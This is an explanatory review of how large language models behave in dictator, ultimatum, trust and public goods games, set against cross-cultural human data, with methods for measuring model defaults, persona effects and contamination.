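# Whose Social Preferences Language Models Default To, and Whether Personas Recover Real Individual Differences

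## Economic games and what they measure

Social preferences are how a person weighs fairness and other people's payoffs and past conduct alongside their own gain. Economists have measured them since the 1980s with small games, usually played for real money, in which sharing, trusting, cooperating or punishing costs the player something. Since about 2022, researchers have had large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games.

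In the simplest of these games, a researcher tells a language model that it has 10 dollars to split with a stranger, who must accept whatever the model gives. The prompt assigns the model no name, trait or country. The model might give 5 dollars. The researcher then starts a new conversation, tells the model to answer as Wanjiru, a 34-year-old schoolteacher from Kenya, and asks again. This time the model might give 3 dollars.

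A model's *default* is the choice it makes with no identity in the prompt. *Persona conditioning* is asking it to answer as a described person or group member. Whose choices, if anyone's, does the default of 5 dollars resemble? Would a teacher like Wanjiru really give 3, or does that number reflect a stereotype of Kenyans? Both questions depend on what it means when a person gives 5 dollars or 3.

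### The four games

*Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a survey of the field, defines people as having social preferences if their utility depends on somebody else's material payoff as well as their own. The standard games test for such preferences by giving the key player one obvious money-maximizing move, and systematic departures from that move count as evidence. Strangers play once and anonymously, so a player can't gain a reputation or a future favour by giving up money.

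In the *dictator game*, one player divides a sum between herself and a recipient who has no say. A selfish dictator would keep everything, but people give away about 20 percent on average. Since the recipient can't retaliate, economists usually read the gift as altruism. Bartoš and Levely (2023), in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*, point out that dislike of inequality or compliance with a norm would produce the same gift. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) adopts the norm explanation, treating an even split as the rule and giving less as a breach that causes the dictator some discomfort, and more of it if she tends to follow rules.

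The *ultimatum game* adds a veto. A proposer offers a share of the pot, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer offers the minimum. In practice, responders end up with roughly 40 percent of the pot, and many reject low offers. A rejection is fairly clean evidence of social preferences, because the responder gives up money to leave the proposer with nothing. An offer is harder to interpret, because a generous proposer may care about the other player or may just fear rejection.

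Comparing a player's ultimatum offer with what the same player gives in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, can help separate altruism from concern about rejection. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison with ten leading language models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* and found that only five offered more when the other side could refuse. In *How does AI Distribute the pie*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) examined models' reasoning for very generous ultimatum offers and traced the offers to the risk of rejection. An offer of 5 from a model is therefore weak evidence of altruism on its own.

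In the *trust game*, both players start with money. The first player, the investor, sends any part of hers to the second, the trustee. The experimenter typically triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns any amount he likes. A selfish trustee returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing. Bartoš and Levely cite a meta-study in which investors sent half their endowment on average and trustees returned about 37 percent of what they received. At those rates, an investor who starts with 10 dollars sends 5, the trustee receives 15 and returns 5.55, and the investor gains 55 cents. Economists call the first move trust and the second trustworthiness, or positive reciprocity. The amount sent is an imperfect measure of trust, because it can also depend on the investor's altruism, appetite for risk, desire to increase the total payoff and fear of betrayal.

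In the *public goods game*, each member of a group splits an endowment between a private account and a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, regardless of who contributed. Suppose four players have 10 dollars each and the multiplier is 1.6. Each dollar in the pot then returns 40 cents to every player, including the contributor. Each player ends with 16 dollars if everyone contributes everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes. If three players contribute everything and one free rider contributes nothing, the free rider ends with 22 dollars and the others with 12 each.

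Selfish players therefore contribute nothing, and most people do the same by the end of a repeated game. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) pooled twelve sets of results from 1,042 subjects and found that 73 percent gave nothing in the final round. Contributions usually start much higher. Many people are conditional cooperators, who give as long as others give but aim slightly below the group average, so the average falls round by round.

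Some public goods games add a second stage in which players see who gave what and can pay to reduce another player's earnings. In one such experiment that Fehr and Gächter reported in 1996, with four players and the same 40-cent return, about 80 percent of people contributed everything in the final round. If players were purely selfish, the second stage would make no difference, because nobody would pay to punish and the threat would be empty. Economists interpret the punishment of free riders as negative reciprocity or as norm enforcement. Some players also punish high contributors, presumably in revenge for earlier fines, so a willingness to punish is not necessarily prosocial.

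### The Fehr-Schmidt utility, worked for a pot of 10

Fehr and Schmidt wanted a single formula that would cover all this behaviour, including the selfish-looking part. For two players, where *x* is one's own payoff and *y* the other player's, it reads:

*U* = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0)

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a person's utility is their own payoff, minus α times the amount by which they are behind, minus β times the amount by which they are ahead. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α, so being behind lowers utility at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. Someone with a β of 1 would burn a dollar to shrink their own lead by a dollar, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A person with an α of 4 will give up a dollar to reduce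 a richer opponent's payoff by $1.25.

Start with a dictator who has 10 dollars and gives away *g*, up to 5. She keeps 10 − *g* and stands 10 − 2*g* ahead, so her utility is

(10 − *g*) − β(10 − 2*g*) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)*g*.

Each dollar she gives costs her one dollar and narrows the gap by two, so giving is worthwhile if 2β exceeds 1, or β exceeds 1/2. In that case she gives until the split is even. With a β of 0.6, keeping everything is worth 4 to her and splitting evenly is worth 5. With a β of 0.25, keeping everything is worth 7.5 and splitting evenly is still worth 5, so she keeps everything. She never gives more than half, because she would then have less than the other player, and α would lower her utility further.

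Now take a responder who faces an offer *s* below 5. Accepting leaves him 10 − 2*s* behind, and rejecting gives both players zero. He accepts only if *s* − α(10 − 2*s*) is at least zero, which rearranges to

*s* ≥ 10α / (1 + 2α).

With an α of 1 the threshold is 3.33. An offer of 3 is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to him and he refuses it, while an offer of 4 is worth 4 − 2 = 2 and he takes it. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a rough distribution of types to match the ultimatum results then available:

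| α | Assumed share of people | Lowest acceptable offer out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | any positive amount |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.50 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.33 |
| 4 | 10% | 4.44 |

An entirely selfish proposer facing a stranger from this population would still give away a third of the pot. If he offers 2.50, 60 percent of responders accept and he expects to earn 4.50. If he offers 4.44, everyone accepts and he earns 5.56. If he offers 3.33, 90 percent accept and he expects to earn 6.00, the most of the three.

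The reverse also happens when several responders compete for one offer. Even a person who hates inequality may accept a very small share, since refusing only gives it to a rival and leaves the proposer just as rich. In the one such experiment available to Fehr and Schmidt, the average acceptance threshold fell below 5 percent of the pot by the last round. Inferring preferences from behaviour therefore requires taking the rules of the particular game into account.

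The formula predicts that people in the dictator game will give either half or nothing. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data refute this. In one well-known experiment, about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, 20 percent gave half and 60 percent gave something in between. Making the penalty for being ahead nonlinear would fix the prediction but complicate the equation. The formula also doesn't explain why α is positive, since a person might reject the same offer because they dislike unequal outcomes or because they want to punish a mean intention.

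The parameters also vary between games. Fehr and Charness report a 2022 meta-analysis of 41 articles in which the human averages are about 0.53 for α and 0.33 for β. (They print α with a minus sign because they define it as the weight on the other player's payoff.) In dictator-type tasks, the averages are 0.27 and 0.39. In strategic games, where people are more likely to see each other as opponents, they are 0.73 and 0.21. A language model's α should therefore be compared with a human α from the same kind of game. Fehr and Charness consider the classic games a poor tool for measuring preferences precisely, and they prefer long series of dictator choices in which the cost of helping or hurting the other player varies.

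BFI's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (2026), a University of Chicago brief on the Araujo and Uhlig study, describes an "altruistic mode" in which a language model gives away well over half. People almost never do this, and no permitted pair of α and β produces it.

### How a language model comes to make a choice

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. *Pretraining* sets the initial probabilities by training the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, which includes people bargaining, sharing and complaining about unfairness. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) note in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that this writing almost certainly also includes the famous papers on these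 games.

*Post-training* then turns this text predictor, the base model, into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers written by people. They also have people rate its outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. A habit of splitting money evenly could come from the base model or from post-training, and one can't tell which from the finished model's choices alone.

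Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus*, had language models play economic games by putting the rules and answer format in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and each turn of the game in the user's message. They repeated each prompt 100 times at a *temperature* of 1. Temperature controls how the model samples from its probabilities. At zero, the model always picks the most likely continuation, while higher settings make the probabilities more even, so the answers vary more. Ross and colleagues also tested whether each model could work out what both players would earn from a given offer. Three of their nine models, all from 2023, failed this test for the ultimatum game, so their choices in that game would have been meaningless.

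A researcher assigns a persona by adding a description to the prompt, anything from "You are a socialist" to pages of biography. This changes the probabilities of the model's answers but not the network itself. A hundred answers to the same prompt at temperature 1 are therefore draws from one distribution, not responses from a hundred people, and their spread depends partly on the temperature the researcher chose.

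The 10 dollars are also imaginary. This seems to matter little when people play the dictator game, since the meta-analysis that Bartoš and Levely cite found no significant difference between hypothetical and paid games. But that finding is about people, who know what 10 dollars is worth to them, and a model has no paid version of the game to compare against.

A language model can have social preferences in the thin sense that economists often use. They infer preferences from choices, and if a model's choices follow a pattern, a utility function can summarize them. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), writing for the US Federal Reserve, take this approach and keep the word "preferences" in quotation marks. Most of their models favoured equal splits, with an estimated aversion to inequality above the usual human level. Ross and colleagues call α "envy" and β "guilt", but these are names for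 coefficients. One of their models, LLaMA 2 13B, rejected every offer, and their fit gave it an enormous α, although no value of α can explain rejecting an even split.

These measurements require a model's choices to follow a consistent pattern, whether or not the model *wants* anything. Ross and colleagues found that most of the models they tested struggled to behave consistently across settings. A model whose choices flip when the setting changes lacks preferences even in this thin sense.

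### Homo silicus

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had language models play the ultimatum game as part of a wider attempt to simulate human subjects. A year later John Horton circulated a draft, with experiments run on GPT-3, that called the simulated player *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. Horton proposed using a language model as economists use *Homo economicus*, by giving it resources, information and preferences, putting it in a situation and seeing what it does. The aim was more to learn about people, cheaply and before running the real experiment, than to study the models.

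The 2026 version of the paper replays six dictator games from a 2002 study by Charness and Rabin on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek, 100 times per game. In one game, the player chooses between 400 for each person and 375 for herself with 750 for the other person. Among the human subjects, 52 percent chose the equal split. Across the six games, the models without a persona chose quite differently from the human subjects and from one another. Llama tended to choose selfishly, while the other three tended to choose the largest combined payoff. If the models had simply memorized the published results, their choices should have been closer to the human ones.

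When given a one-line persona such as "You only care about fairness between players", all four models chose almost exactly as it implied. Horton and colleagues then mixed selfish, fair-minded and total-maximizing personas in the proportions that best matched the human choices, and tested the mixture on a different set of two-stage games. The mixture's mean squared error on those games was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for the models with no persona.

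That is a real gain, but these personas include an explicit preference that the model only has to apply. A persona such as "a 34-year-old schoolteacher from Kenya" includes none, so the model has to infer one from what it has learned about teachers and Kenyans. Horton and colleagues warn that simulations using demographic prompts like this may produce caricatures.

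## Choosing human data from many societies as the benchmark

Judging whether a simulated Kenyan schoolteacher is a caricature requires knowing how real Kenyans play economic games. Until the late 1990s, economists knew little about how anyone other than university students played them. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta made similar offers in the ultimatum game, which could mean either that culture matters little or that students are alike everywhere. Behavioural scientists now use the acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) for the populations that supply most of their subjects. A benchmark drawn only from those populations can't show whether a model's default resembles people in general or just WEIRD ones.

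### Ultimatum offers in small-scale societies

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found that Machiguenga farmers in the Peruvian Amazon offered far less than students did. To see whether this was a fluke, a team of field researchers ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports the results for 564 anonymous pairs, each of which played once for at least a day's local wages.

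Students offer 40 to 45 percent of the pot on average. In the fifteen societies, average offers ranged from about a quarter, among the Machiguenga and the Quichua of Ecuador, to 57 percent, among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Rejections varied as much. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received, many of them low, while the Hadza of Tanzania refused 43 percent of offers of a fifth or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. No permitted β in the Fehr-Schmidt formula explains this pattern. Henrich and colleagues suggest that it reflects local gift-giving, in which accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

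Two features of a society explained 47 percent of the variance in average offers: how much its economy depends on cooperation beyond the family, and how far it is integrated into markets. These measures are rough because the researchers ranked the societies themselves. Age, sex, schooling and wealth did not consistently predict what an individual offered. This is a problem for persona prompts, which often consist of those attributes.

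A second round of experiments used better measures. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) tested 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new, and sampled adults at random within each community. It measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that it buys. It also ran the dictator game in all fifteen populations, up from three in the first round, and added a game in which a third player can pay to fine an ungenerous dictator.

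Average dictator offers ranged from 26 to 47 percent across populations, and market integration accounted for 52 percent of the variation between them. Larger communities punished low offers more. But market integration, religion, age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size together explained only 8 to 14 percent of the variance in individual offers.

### Public goods games in sixteen cities

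In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter studied students so that age, education and class would differ little from place to place. In sixteen cities, 1,120 undergraduates played the same public goods game for real money. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token put in the pot returned 0.4 to every member. In the punishment rounds, a player could also spend one token to take three away from another member.

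Without punishment, students in Boston contributed 9.3 tokens on average and students in Muscat, the capital of Oman, contributed 10.0. With punishment, the Boston average rose to 18.0 while the Muscat average stayed at 9.9. A model tested only on the game without punishment could match both cities and still be far off for one of them when punishment is added.

The cities differed mainly in whom people punished. Students everywhere paid to punish free riders, and the amounts varied only weakly between cities. In some cities they also punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this *antisocial punishment*, and players did more of it after being fined in the previous round. It was most common in Muscat and least common in Boston. Students contributed less in cities with more of it, with a rank correlation of −0.90. In five of the sixteen cities,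 punishment did not significantly raise contributions.

In earlier experiments with comparable designs in the United States and Western Europe, punishment had always raised contributions. A model that learned from that literature might predict the same effect everywhere.

Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010), in *Culture and cooperation*, later sorted the cities into six cultural areas and calculated how much of the variance in contributions each source explained. Culture explained 3.9 percent without punishment and 21.3 percent with it, so how much cultures differ depends heavily on the game. The group of four a student was placed in explained more in both cases, at 29.3 and 35.4 percent.

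### A survey of 76 countries

The Global Preference Survey (GPS) covers many more countries, but it uses survey questions instead of games. For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016) added twelve questions to the 2012 Gallup World Poll and collected answers from about 80,000 people in 76 countries. The samples are representative of each country and have a median size of 1,000. Together, the countries hold about 90 percent of the world's population.

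To measure altruism, interviewers asked people how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros, and how willing they were to give to good causes. To measure positive reciprocity, they asked people how willing they were to return a favour, and which of six presents they would give a stranger who had helped them when they were lost. They measured negative reciprocity with three self-ratings about revenge and punishing unfairness, and trust with a single rating of whether other people have only the best intentions. The sums of money were hypothetical, and Falk and colleagues scaled them to each country's median household income.

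They then split the variance of each preference into *between-country variance*, the spread of the country averages, and *within-country variance*, the spread of individuals around their own country's average.

| Preference | Between countries | Within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 91.0% |
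| Trust | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% | 93.0% |

Every preference varies far more within countries than between them. Similarly, in the games played in small-scale societies, group membership accounted for only about 12 percent of the variance in individual ultimatum offers.

Countries do still differ. When Falk and colleagues compared every possible pair of countries, about 80 percent of the differences in average altruism were statistically significant. But with a thousand people per country, even a modest difference is significant. If the standard deviation across all individuals is set to 1, their figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.35 for country averages and 0.94 for individuals within a country. If two countries' averages are 0.35 apart and answers are roughly bell-shaped, a random person from the more altruistic country will be more altruistic than a random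 person from the other only about 60 percent of the time. A model that makes nearly every simulated citizen of the first country more altruistic than nearly every simulated citizen of the second has exaggerated the difference, even if it ranks the countries correctly.

Part of the within-country variance must be noise, because people misunderstand questions or answer carelessly. Noise largely cancels out in an average over a thousand people, so it barely changes the variance between countries but makes the within-country share too high. For altruism, however, about three quarters of the total variance would have to be noise before real differences within countries shrank to the size of those between them. Given how consistently people are known to answer such questions, Falk and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that measurement error alone explains why measured preferences vary more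 within countries than between them.

### Matching the data to the test

Each dataset suits some tests of a language model better than others.

| Dataset | Useful for testing | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen societies, Henrich and colleagues | Whether a model can reproduce play far from the student norm | Samples as small as ten pairs; procedures varied between sites |
| Second round, Henrich | Sharing and punishment among ordinary adults, with individual attributes | About 30 pairs or trios per game in most populations |
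| Sixteen cities, Herrmann and colleagues | How a model reacts to others over many rounds | Students only |
| GPS, Falk and colleagues | Country averages and the spread of individuals within each country | Hypothetical questions, one interview per person |

A tester first has to choose between paid games and hypothetical questions. Gächter and colleagues prefer paid games because people answering a survey can claim to be generous without giving up any money. That is a good reason to use paid games with people, but a language model is never paid, so the hypothetical GPS questions put people and models in more similar positions. Donating an imaginary 1,000 euros to charity still differs from splitting 10 dollars with a stranger, and a model that matches people on one may not match them on the other. It is safest to compare a model's survey answers with human survey answers, and its choices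 in games with human choices in the same games.

Sampling involves a similar trade-off. Herrmann and colleagues used such similar students that background differences are unlikely to explain the gap between Boston and Muscat. But that similarity also means the students don't represent Americans or Omanis in general. Random samples of adults are more representative, but only of the places where researchers drew them. Four of the fifteen populations in Henrich's second round live in Kenya, but together they don't represent the country. Only the GPS has nationally representative samples.

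Averages can also mislead. In a public goods game, the Tsimane contributed 54 percent of their money on average, and very few of them gave everything or nothing. Students at the University of Michigan, who played a slightly different version, averaged 43 percent, but a third of them gave nothing and about a quarter gave everything. A model that contributes half every time is close to both averages, but it imitates the Tsimane tolerably and the students poorly, because most of the students gave everything or nothing. Comparing whole distributions, rather than just means, reveals this difference.

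The last choice is between one decision per person and several. Suppose one person gives 2 dollars in a dictator game and another gives 5. The first may be less generous, or may have been distracted that day. A person's answer on one occasion is the sum of three parts:

answer = group average + the person's stable departure from it + noise on that occasion

When each person answers only once, researchers can't distinguish the second part, stable departures, from the third, noise. If the same people answer again some weeks later, their stable departures recur and the noise mostly does not. The covariance between the two sets of answers within groups then estimates how much of the variance is stable. This matters for testing personas because a simulated Wanjiru that doesn't match the real Wanjiru's single answer may have missed something lasting about her or just a passing mood.

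None of the datasets above is ideal for this. The GPS asks two or three questions about most preferences, but all in one interview. The students in the sixteen cities made ten contribution decisions in each condition, but they reacted to the same three partners throughout. Even so, Gächter and colleagues could attribute only 16.0 percent of the variance in contributions in the condition without punishment to differences between individuals, and 43.4 percent remained unexplained. When they ran the same analysis on random numbers, individual differences still accounted for 7.5 percent, so part of the 16 percent is probably an artefact.

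### Results the model may already know

These studies are famous, so a language model's training data probably includes accounts of them. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* retold the antisocial punishment results for general readers, and the students' choices are in a public archive as Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's *Data from: Antisocial punishment across societies*. If a model offers 26 percent when asked to play as a Machiguenga farmer, the offer may be a prediction of how such a farmer would behave, or it may be the published average repeated. A model that repeats the average would seem to simulate the Machiguenga well but would fail on a neighbouring people whom nobody has studied. Machine learning researchers call this problem *contamination*.

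Models don't automatically recall published results. Horton and colleagues found that models without a persona did not reproduce the published choices in a well-known set of dictator games. But the name of a society is a much stronger cue than an unlabelled game. A tester can ask the model what the Machiguenga offered. A correct answer shows that the model can recall the result, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the result had no influence.

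Unpublished data are the cleanest solution. If researchers collect human answers after a model's training text ends, or never release them, the model can't have been trained on them. Collecting new answers is expensive, and the protection lasts only until they appear in a later model's training text.

A tester might instead change the group size, the number of rounds or the return on each token so that the published answer no longer applies. But people play differently when the rules change, so the altered game needs its own human players. If the tester only renames the currency, no new players are needed, but a model may still recognize the game.

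Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) give an example of altered games with new human data in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They varied fourteen features of the public goods game, including group size, length and whether players could chat, and ran 360 versions with 7,100 people. In the first and larger wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment, much as older studies would suggest. Its effect on the group's earnings ranged from a 44 percent loss to a 43 percent gain, depending on the version. A model could predict the rise in contributions from memory, but predicting the earnings would require working out how each version's rules affect behaviour. Alsobay and colleagues recruited their players from two online platforms, so their data cover a wider range of games but not of countries. The training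 data of models trained since 2025 may include this study too.

### Do games measure preferences or familiarity?

When Orma herders in Kenya played the public goods game, the instructions were neutral, but the players immediately called it *harambee*, the collection that a community takes up to build a school or a road. They contributed 58 percent on average, and a quarter of them gave everything. A sceptic could say that this measures how the Orma behave at a harambee and is weak evidence of how much they care about other people. The same objection could apply to the link with market integration, since people who buy their food from strangers have more practice with cash and anonymity.

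Henrich accepts much of this. He thinks the games bring out a society's norms for dealing with people outside lasting relationships, and that experimenters should be cautious about treating the results as direct evidence of human nature. Confusion about the rules is a less serious worry. The field researchers usually tested players' understanding beforehand, and among the Mapuche of Chile, how well people understood the game did not predict how they played. However, Hadza women who understood the game better made larger offers.

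The best reply to the sceptic is how Falk and colleagues built the GPS. They asked people a wide range of survey questions, had the same people make paid choices in experiments, and kept the questions that together best predicted those choices. A question about giving to good causes has little in common with a laboratory game, so if the answer predicts how someone plays, the play must partly reflect something the person also brings to other situations. Falk and colleagues also found that people with stronger social preferences on the survey more often reported donating, volunteering and helping strangers, and that these links were similar in almost all countries.

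This reply is weaker outside Germany, where the evidence that game play reflects a lasting preference is more indirect. Falk and colleagues validated the questions against paid choices in Germany. The pre-tests in 22 other countries checked whether people understood the questions, not whether the answers predicted paid choices. The donating and volunteering are also self-reported.

Both explanations can be partly true, since a generous person may be even more generous when a game resembles a harambee. A comparison between a model and the Orma should therefore use the neutral instructions that the Orma heard. A prompt that mentions harambee would give the model a connection that the human players made themselves.

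## Measuring how a model plays when it is given no persona

Before comparing a model with the Orma or anyone else, a tester has to measure the model's default. Sampling many answers to one prompt isn't enough, because changing the currency or the answer format can shift the whole distribution of answers.

### From a prompt to an estimate

The prompt should state all the rules in neutral terms, including what each player earns for each combination of moves. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models with no system prompt and replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with labels such as "Option J" and "Option F", drawing a new pair of letters for each trial.

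The tester then checks comprehension by asking what both players would earn after particular moves. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, did this and corrected wrong answers with worked examples before having ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games in the winter of 2023–24. The check takes little effort, but researchers usually skip it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed twelve published experiments and found that nearly all left out comprehension questions and examples.

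The next step is to collect repeated answers, usually 50 to 100 per version of the prompt, each from a fresh conversation. Ou and colleagues requested 30 one-shot games at a time, so later answers could copy earlier ones, and their several hundred games provide less evidence than the same number of independent games would. Wang and colleagues recommend using the developer's default temperature and a fixed random seed. They also ask researchers to report the share of invalid answers, such as refusals and impossible amounts. Only four of the twelve experiments reported it.

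The tester repeats all this with different wordings, option labels, stakes and counterparts. If the answers stay the same, it makes sense to speak of a default for that game. Otherwise, the result should include how much they changed.

A single offer also reveals little about preferences, since any β above 1/2 in the Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts an even split. It is better to have a responder accept or reject every possible offer, or a dictator divide money at several exchange rates, so that a dollar given up is worth 50 cents to the recipient in one round and two dollars in another. Wang and colleagues used 25 such divisions and scored each model's consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means that some utility function could have produced all the choices. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored between 0.968 and 0.999, at or above the human averages of 0.86 to 0.967. When all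 25 questions came in one prompt, Llama's score fell to 0.756 and Qwen's to 0.889. A high score is easy to get, because a model that allocates 50 of its 100 points every time is perfectly consistent.

The last step is to fit a utility function that separates preference from noise. Let *p* be the share of the pot that the model offers and *v*(*p*) the Fehr-Schmidt utility of that offer. In a random-utility model, the probability of offering *p* is

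exp(*v*(*p*)/λ) / Σ exp(*v*(*i*)/λ),

where the sum runs over all possible offers *i*. With λ near zero, the model almost always picks the offer with the highest utility. With a large λ, it picks nearly at random.

### Giving when a refusal costs nothing

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) fitted this kind of model to ten open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. Unusually, the recipient in their dictator game can reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot, so a selfish dictator still offers nothing.

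They varied the size of the pot, whether the prompt asked for reasons, and the model's role. In one version the model advised "Player A", in another it played Player A, and in a third the prompt addressed it directly as a player. The offers below are implied by their regressions for prompts that don't ask for reasons. The last two columns convert their estimates out of logarithms and use the standard labels.

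| Model | Offer as adviser | Offer as Player A | Offer when addressed directly | β (being ahead) | α (being behind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
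| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | none | none |

Eight of the ten models offered close to half as Player A. Gemma 3 offered nothing in any role, which left no variation to estimate from. Offers hardly changed with the size of the pot but often changed with the role. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, offered about half as Player A but advised someone else in the same position to offer 6 percent, so no single pair of parameters describes both answers.

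It is also doubtful that the models understood the game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent by noting that people commonly accept such offers, and Gemma 3 justified a minimal offer by predicting that the other player would prefer something to nothing. Both reasons apply to the ultimatum game rather than this one. A model's stated reasons are poor evidence of what produced its answer, but these are what one would expect from a model that had confused the two games. Cook and colleagues also ran a control game in which the recipient picks which share to take, so even a selfish player should split evenly. The eight models they report on for this game split roughly evenly, but so would a model that answers "half" to everything.

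Cook and colleagues cite human values of about 0.42 and 0.49 to show that nearly all the models dislike inequality more than people do. They swap the usual labels, using α for aversion to being ahead, but the human values may follow the usual labels. This matters little here because every human average in the meta-analysis that Fehr and Charness report is below 0.75.

A bigger problem is that the offers don't determine the size of the estimates. Under the formula that Cook and colleagues print, offers in one dictator game determine only (2β − 1)/λ, which sets how fast offers below half become unlikely, and (2α + 1)/λ, which does the same above half. These two quantities can't determine the three unknowns α, β and λ. For Phi 4, the published values are a β of 1.48, an α of 1.82 and a λ of 0.31, but a β of 0.81, an α of 0.24 and a λ of 0.10 predict the same offers. The offers do establish that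 β is above 1/2 for most of these models, compared with a human average of 0.39 in dictator-type tasks. So the models are probably more averse to being ahead than the average person, but we can't tell by how much without varying the exchange rate.

Cook and colleagues then tried to change the offers in three ways. One was *masking*, in which they rewrote the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs. A trader can offer a buyer a discount, and gets the full price if the buyer declines. Offers fell towards zero, and both Llama 4 models' offers fell to exactly zero. The models' written reasoning suggests that masking lowers offers partly because the models no longer recognize a well-known experiment. But masking also removes the reason to share, since few people think they owe a currency buyer a discount. Without human answers to the same prompt, we can't tell whether masking reduces the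 models' generosity more than it would people's.

Personas had much less effect. Cook and colleagues gave seven of the models 60 fictional American profiles and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The assigned profile explained 65 percent of the variance in Gemma 3's offers but at most 6 percent in the other six models, which largely kept their default behavior.

The third method, a *control vector*, changes the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. Cook and colleagues recorded how that activity differed when the same prompt described "a rationally optimizing agent" rather than "a fair and equitable agent". Adding this difference while a model ran pushed its offers towards zero, and subtracting it pushed them towards half. At extreme settings even Gemma 3 made roughly equal offers, so its offers of zero don't reflect an inability to share.

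### Offers that the other side can refuse

Araujo and Uhlig, in a study published by BFI, varied the stakes and opponents in the ultimatum game most systematically. They asked six models to divide sums from $10 to $10,000, either on the model's own behalf or as advice to a person, with a human or another AI as the responder. They also asked for the lowest share a responder should accept.

| Model | Average offer | Change per tenfold rise in stakes | Lowest acceptable share |
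|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | not significant | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 points | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1% | −5.1 points | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 points | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 points | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 points | 36.3% |

Llama 3.3's average offer seems to match the human average of a little over 40 percent, but it combines offers of around 90 percent when the model plays for itself with advice to offer around 20 percent. DeepSeek offered 27 points more to a human than to an AI, while Gemma 3 offered 24 points less to a human than to an AI. When Gemma 3 advised a person who faced an AI, the fitted offer rose from zero at $10 to 86 percent at $10,000, which no theory of fairness predicts.

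Within any one condition, though, most models gave nearly the same answer every time. The stakes, the two players' types and their interactions explain 84 to 94 percent of the variance for four of the six models, but only 29 percent for GPT-5 mini and 14 percent for Mistral. An average over conditions can therefore describe a choice that the model almost never makes.

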